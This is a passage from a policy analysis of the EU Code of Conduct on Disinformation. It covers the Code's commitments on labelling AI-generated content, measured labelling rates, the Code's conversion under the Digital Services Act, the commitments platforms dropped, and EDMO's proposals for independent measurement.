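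Two other commitments in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation partly fill the gap. Commitment 14 lists malicious deepfakes among manipulative practices, and signatories must report how often they found each practice and what they did about it. Under Commitment 20, signatories promise to develop tools that help users check where content came from and how it has been edited.

The Commission soon wanted more than this. Generative AI was on the agenda when Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová met the signatories on 5 June 2023, according to Pingen's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*. ETCentric's *EU Urges Tech Companies to Label All AI-Generated Content* reports that she asked them to set up a separate track within the Code to discuss generative AI. She said companies should "clearly label" services that could spread AI-generated disinformation,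 according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU Urges Big Tech to Alert Users About AI’s Dark Sides*.

The platforms' next reports, published that September, described safeguards for their new generative-AI systems and features, according to EUbusiness. Akin Gump's *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023) reports that Jourová welcomed the first steps to tell users when content was synthetic but urged the companies to do more before the 2024 elections. When signatories converted the Code in 2025, they kept the 2022 text apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble, and Commitment 15 still contains no explicit duty to label synthetic content.

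### What EDMO has said about it

EDMO has paid much less attention to these promises than to those on research and fact-checking. Commitment 15 was not among the eight that Botan and Meyer graded. AI appears in their report only where companies mentioned it under other headings. TikTok, for example, listed its labels for AI-generated content, and Microsoft described tools for detecting synthetic media but gave no figures on their use.

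The CoP Monitor gave the chapter that contains Commitment 15 a score of 1.9, but Mündges and Park's article gives no separate result for the AI measures. Their work also predates most of the platforms' current rules on AI content.

The central project seems never to have published a formal position on Commitment 15. In 2024 Cesarini and colleagues listed generative AI's potential to create and spread disinformation among the "critical aspects" that platforms had begun to report on, but did not assess what the platforms had written. None of EDMO's eight structural indicators covers AI-generated content.

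### How much AI-generated mis/disinformation carries a label

The best evidence on labelling comes from SIMODS, whose team added an AI indicator of its own for October 2025. For every post they had already classed as false or misleading, fact-checkers judged whether it contained AI-generated images or video, and whether the platform or the creator had clearly marked it. Science Feedback reports these shares of AI-generated posts among all the mis/disinformation on each platform:

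- TikTok: 24%
- YouTube: 19%
- Facebook: 7%
- X: 4.4%
- Instagram: 2.6%
- LinkedIn: none

The prevalence of false posts on TikTok was 25%, and false posts with AI-generated visuals made up about 6% of the credible, false and unverifiable posts in the TikTok sample. More than half of the AI-generated false posts on both TikTok and YouTube were about health. In one YouTube video, a fictitious "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had no AI label and had been viewed 61,700 times.

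Only 16.5% of the AI-generated mis/disinformation across all six platforms was visibly marked. Labelled posts on TikTok almost certainly made up 14% of the combined total, with 1.8% on Facebook and 0.9% on YouTube, since these figures add up to roughly 16.5%. Science Feedback presents them as each platform's own labelling rate, but the overall rate could not then be higher than the rate on every platform. TikTok's own rate must be higher than 14%, and most of the labels in the sample were on TikTok.

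The platforms' rules help explain this. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content and shows the label on the video itself. Meta's label can be behind a menu, and YouTube's appears in the video description. X and LinkedIn have no specific policy on AI-generated content and no clear requirement to label it.

The true share of AI-generated content may well be higher than SIMODS found, because fact-checkers judged images and video by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text. The figures cannot show a trend because the project did not measure AI content in its first wave, although Science Feedback describes them as a sign of rapid growth. Labels would also solve only part of the problem. If the honey video were labelled, viewers would know that the doctor was artificial, but the medical claim would remain uncorrected.

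### The AI Act's own code on marking

The transparency obligations mentioned in Commitment 15 are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use such systems professionally must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. EU legislators agreed on a proposal to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking rule.

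A separate code explains how to fulfil these duties. Independent experts drew it up and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists a Madalina Botan as one of the vice-chairs. She is apparently the co-author of EDMO's 2025 report, but that does not make the code an EDMO position.

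This code is also voluntary, but it leaves companies less choice than the Code on disinformation. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), signatories must accept every commitment in the section that applies to them. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50 by other means.

Article 50 covers those who make or professionally use generative AI, so a platform does not take on these duties merely by hosting a user's AI-generated video. The marking rule could still make labelling easier for platforms. YouTube already displays a notice when a file's metadata show that a video is entirely AI-generated, and more files should carry such marks as providers comply. Each platform's policy will still largely determine whether viewers see a label.

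## What changed when the Code became part of the Digital Services Act, and what did EDMO want from the change?

The Code's text barely changed in 2025, but independent auditors now have to check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed. Before this requirement took effect, those platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022. EDMO had wanted an independent body with secure funding to run the structural indicators and supply the results to the DSA's regulators, but no such body seems to exist yet.

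### From request to conversion

In October 2024 the signatories asked for the Code to become a code of conduct under the DSA (Hermanns 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission had to assess the request, as did the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the DSA. The signatories submitted their supporting documents in January 2025, including new lists of the commitments each large platform accepted. On 13 February the Commission and the Board published separate positive assessments, and the conversion took effect on 1 July.

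Both assessments also include requests, summarised in the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Signatories should extend the Rapid Response System to all national elections. Fact-checkers and civil-society groups use this system to alert platforms to urgent content around elections. Platforms should also provide the data needed to measure the structural indicators and develop new ones. The announcement set no deadline for either request.

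### What signing the Code means now

Four articles of the DSA give the Code its new status:

- Article 34 obliges very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to public debate, elections and public security. The DSA's preamble treats disinformation as one such risk.
- Article 35 obliges them to reduce those risks and recognises adherence to a code of conduct as one way of doing so.
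- Article 37 obliges them to pay for an independent audit every year, which covers their promises under a code as well as their legal duties. If the auditor finds problems, the company has a month to respond to the recommendations.
- Article 45 provides for voluntary codes on systemic risks, which the Commission and the Board assess and monitor.

Signing the Code is still voluntary, and a company can leave it. But Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* points out that, under the DSA's preamble, refusing to join without a valid explanation can count against a platform. The same preamble also states that joining and implementing a code does not in itself establish compliance with the DSA.

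Suppose Meta replaced its European fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to each other's posts. It could avoid breaking the Code by dropping the relevant commitments first, but it would still have to persuade the Commission that the notes reduced the risk adequately. If it failed, the Commission could find a breach of Article 35 and fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The fine would be for breaking the law, and the Code would only be evidence of what a platform could reasonably have done. Science Feedback therefore slightly overstates the change in its second report when it describes the conversion as creating a legal basis for enforcement "for the first time".

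It is less clear how much of the Code a company must accept to benefit. The Commission's announcement refers to "full adherence". The preamble to the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) refers to all commitments "relevant and pertinent" to a company's services, and each company decides which ones those are.

### What the platforms dropped

Democracy Reporting International, a civil-society organisation and signatory of the Code, compared the measures that 11 services of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had accepted in 2022 and in January 2025. It counted 132 measures in total, including four commitments that have no measures of their own. On average, a service accepted 76.8 of them in 2022 and 52.8 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

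| Area | Average accepted, 2022 | Average accepted, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising revenue | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Support for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Manipulative behaviour | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Monitoring of the Code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| Transparency Centre | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
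| Task-force | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

The headline figure understates the change because it includes the last three rows, which concern the Code's own administration and where platforms kept most of the measures. Excluding those rows, the average fell by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. More than half of the measures the average service still accepts concern reporting and meetings.

Microsoft cut the most. LinkedIn went from 99 measures to 47 and Bing from 75 to 33. TikTok went from 114 to 72 and YouTube from 77 to 58, while Facebook and Instagram each kept 96 of slightly more than 110. The companies' reasons varied:

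- **Fact-checking.** Google left the whole chapter for Search and YouTube, calling the measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" and its existing ones effective. LinkedIn also left, saying the measures were out of proportion to its risks. Meta kept nearly all of them but said it would keep reviewing whether they applied. TikTok kept some, on condition that similar services did the same.
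- **Political advertising.** Google, Microsoft and TikTok said the measures no longer applied because they ban such advertising.
- **Support for users.** LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" and said that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague.

Some of these reasons are weak. In its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed work with external fact-checkers among its safeguards. A platform that bans political advertising still has to recognise it, and Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. LinkedIn's complaint about vague terms is stronger, since an auditor needs something definite to check. Democracy Reporting International replies that the Code's reporting elements make it easier to audit than the DSA's general duties.

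All four companies dropped Commitment 27, the promise to support an independent body that would vet researchers. This may matter less now that Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers a legal route to non-public data. Bing also gave up nearly all its commitments on manipulative behaviour, including Commitment 15 on AI systems.

A company can drop a commitment and still continue the activity, and some of the dropped commitments had produced little. Microsoft, which dropped the most, also received EDMO's lowest grades. But Google's two "High" grades were for fact-checking, and it had left the Code's fact-checking chapter by the time EDMO published the grades.

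### What EDMO wanted

EDMO had set out its own plan in March 2024, while the conversion was still being prepared. Under Commitment 41, signatories were to measure the structural indicators themselves. Nenadić and colleagues argued that signatories have an inherent conflict of interest when they evaluate their own instrument, and that experience had shown the arrangement to be "deficient and hardly implementable". They wanted to keep the service-level indicators in the Code and give the structural ones to an independent research institution or project.

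Regulators could use the measurements to judge whether following the Code reduces a platform's risks. The results could also inform the annual audits and show whether platforms give researchers the data access that the DSA requires. EDMO wanted measurements twice a year, with extra rounds during elections, wars and other emergencies. It also wanted funding that lasted several years, and suggested that the money could come from an EU pilot project, regular fixed payments by signatories, or fines under the DSA.

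Each funding source has a drawback. EU money would make the measuring body dependent on the Commission. Payments from signatories could give platforms the kind of influence they had over the TrustLab pilot, unless the amounts were fixed in advance. Fines are irregular, and the Commission imposed the first one under the DSA only in December 2025.

EDMO called itself "an excellent and natural choice" for the job. Its hubs already covered the whole EU, and the signatories had agreed in the Task-force's working group that it was one of the best candidates to coordinate the measurements in the long term. But EDMO said it lacked the resources and was "not an entity", only a set of separately funded projects with different timetables. A measurement that relied on all the hubs could therefore lose coverage of a country whenever a grant ended.

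EDMO's next recommendations came in June 2025, just before the conversion took effect. Botan and Meyer called for stronger enforcement of the reporting requirements and mandatory independent audits. The law was about to require the audits, but they do not replace the measurements EDMO had asked for a year earlier. Auditors check whether a company kept its promises, and it could keep all of them while disinformation became more prevalent on its platform.

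### Is EDMO independent enough?

EDMO's argument about conflicts of interest also applies to EDMO itself. The Commission has endorsed the Code as a benchmark, so it has reason to want the Code to look successful. If EDMO ran the indicators with EU money, it would be judging its funder's policy. EDMO also considered itself well suited to the well-funded role it was recommending be created.

EDMO's best answer to doubts about its independence is its demand for multi-year funding, which would make it harder for a funder to punish an unwelcome result. It can also point to Botan and Meyer, who judged the platforms' efforts "very limited" in work paid for under three EU contracts. But they were mainly criticising companies, and a finding that embarrassed the Commission would be better evidence.

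EDMO's hubs give space to critics of the EU's approach. The hub for Belgium and Luxembourg hosted a lecture by Alvaro Oleart and Luis Bouza García on the move from self-regulation to co-regulation, in which companies make voluntary promises and public authorities supervise them. The lecture's title, as given in EDMO Belux's *Recording of the webinar with Alvaro Oleart and Luis Bouza‐García*, refers to "the framing power of Big Tech business lobbies".

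### Do the platforms control the process?

Critics can point out that the companies helped write the commitments and choose which ones to accept. The companies also pay their auditors and, under the Code's preamble, give them the benchmarks that the companies use to check their own compliance. These benchmarks may differ from one company to the next. In *The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025), Stephan Mündges of the EFCSN says this leaves platforms considerable "wiggle room", and that nobody can measure the quality of the audits without guidance from the Commission.

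Alexandre Alaphilippe, who heads the research group EU DisinfoLab, says that for eight years the EU has repeatedly introduced a mechanism, everyone has implemented and reviewed it, and the EU has then designed another. He also told Jahangir that civil-society groups are expected to monitor more under the new Code but get no money for it, while the platforms have ample resources.

Defenders reply that without the Code, the rules would be less detailed, not stricter. The DSA does not define the systemic risks linked to disinformation, and Stanislav Matejka of the European Platform of Regulatory Authorities argues that the Code fills this gap with concrete measures. Democracy Reporting International adds that the Code's reports have been the only source of figures on how many researchers applied for platforms' public data under the DSA and how many were accepted. WhatsApp and Messenger have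 also accepted measures on private messaging, although they are in principle outside the DSA's scope.

These are real benefits, but the withdrawals of January 2025 support the critics. Companies could shorten their lists of promises just before auditors started checking them, and the Commission and the Board still endorsed the Code. Whether that matters depends on whether the Commission makes companies justify what they do instead.

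### Does the Code threaten free speech?

Other critics worry that the Code is too strong. Most disinformation is legal, and the Code's definition also includes false content that people share in good faith. A company might suppress lawful posts to avoid large fines, even if nobody orders it to.

The Code's safeguards include a definition of disinformation that leaves out satire, parody, reporting errors and clearly identified partisan commentary, and a requirement that signatories respect fundamental rights and the principle of proportionality. The experts Jahangir interviewed say that the DSA and the Code are meant to reduce risks that platforms create, and do not require platforms to remove content. Many of the measures concern advertising, data and labels.

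These replies cover what the rules require, but not how a cautious company might behave. EDMO's 2024 proposal would have provided some evidence on the second point, because its fact-checking indicator included both the share of posts wrongly selected for a fact-check and a check on the quality of the results. The indicator has not yet been measured.

### Reports, audits and enforcement since July 2025

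On 24 March 2026, signatories published their first reports under the Code's new status, covering July to December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) is still based on the January 2025 list of commitments, so Meta had apparently not yet used its option to leave the fact-checking chapter.

The audits take longer because the Code enters their scope only in the third annual cycle, for 2025–2026, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that companies had still not published all of this year's risk assessments and audits on 1 December 2026, so there is no complete picture of how signatories did.

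In the previous audit cycle, 19 of the 21 platforms whose audits Compact covers received a negative overall opinion, but only 6% of auditors' opinions on individual obligations were negative. A company could likewise fail on the Code because of a few commitments or many, which suggests that readers should look beyond the overall verdict.

In its risk assessment, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform.

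The Commission has begun to fine platforms under the DSA, but the best-known cases have little to do with the Code. It fined X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, and AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal and unsafe products. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. The Code's list of signatories in February 2025 covered none of these three.

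### Who measures the indicators, and where EDMO fits in

Science Feedback's SIMODS project is still the main source of measurements, but it is not what EDMO proposed. It depends on project funding, and Science Feedback is a signatory of the Code. A fact-checker has little reason to make the platforms look good, though it could benefit from showing that disinformation is a serious problem.

EDMO has also gained a role with the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, an EU body for cooperation against information manipulation that began work in February 2026. In late September, the Centre started the pilot phase of a Stakeholder Platform with EDMO and the EFCSN, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy* (2026). EDMO welcomed the invitation in its *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience launches the pilot phase* (2026).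 Other organisations can apply until 17 January 2027, and the full platform should start work that spring.

The Centre's announced projects include an EU blueprint for countering foreign information manipulation, shared methods for detecting it, an election handbook and training for officials. They do not include the structural indicators. EDMO's new role fits its recent shift towards monitoring and early warning, but does not come with the resources or legal form EDMO said it needed to measure whether the Code works.

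Regulators are extending the co-regulatory model. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) reported after its meeting of 19 November that the Commission was exploring another code of conduct under Article 45, on online scams. The Commission also expected to adopt revised election guidelines for platforms before the end of the year.
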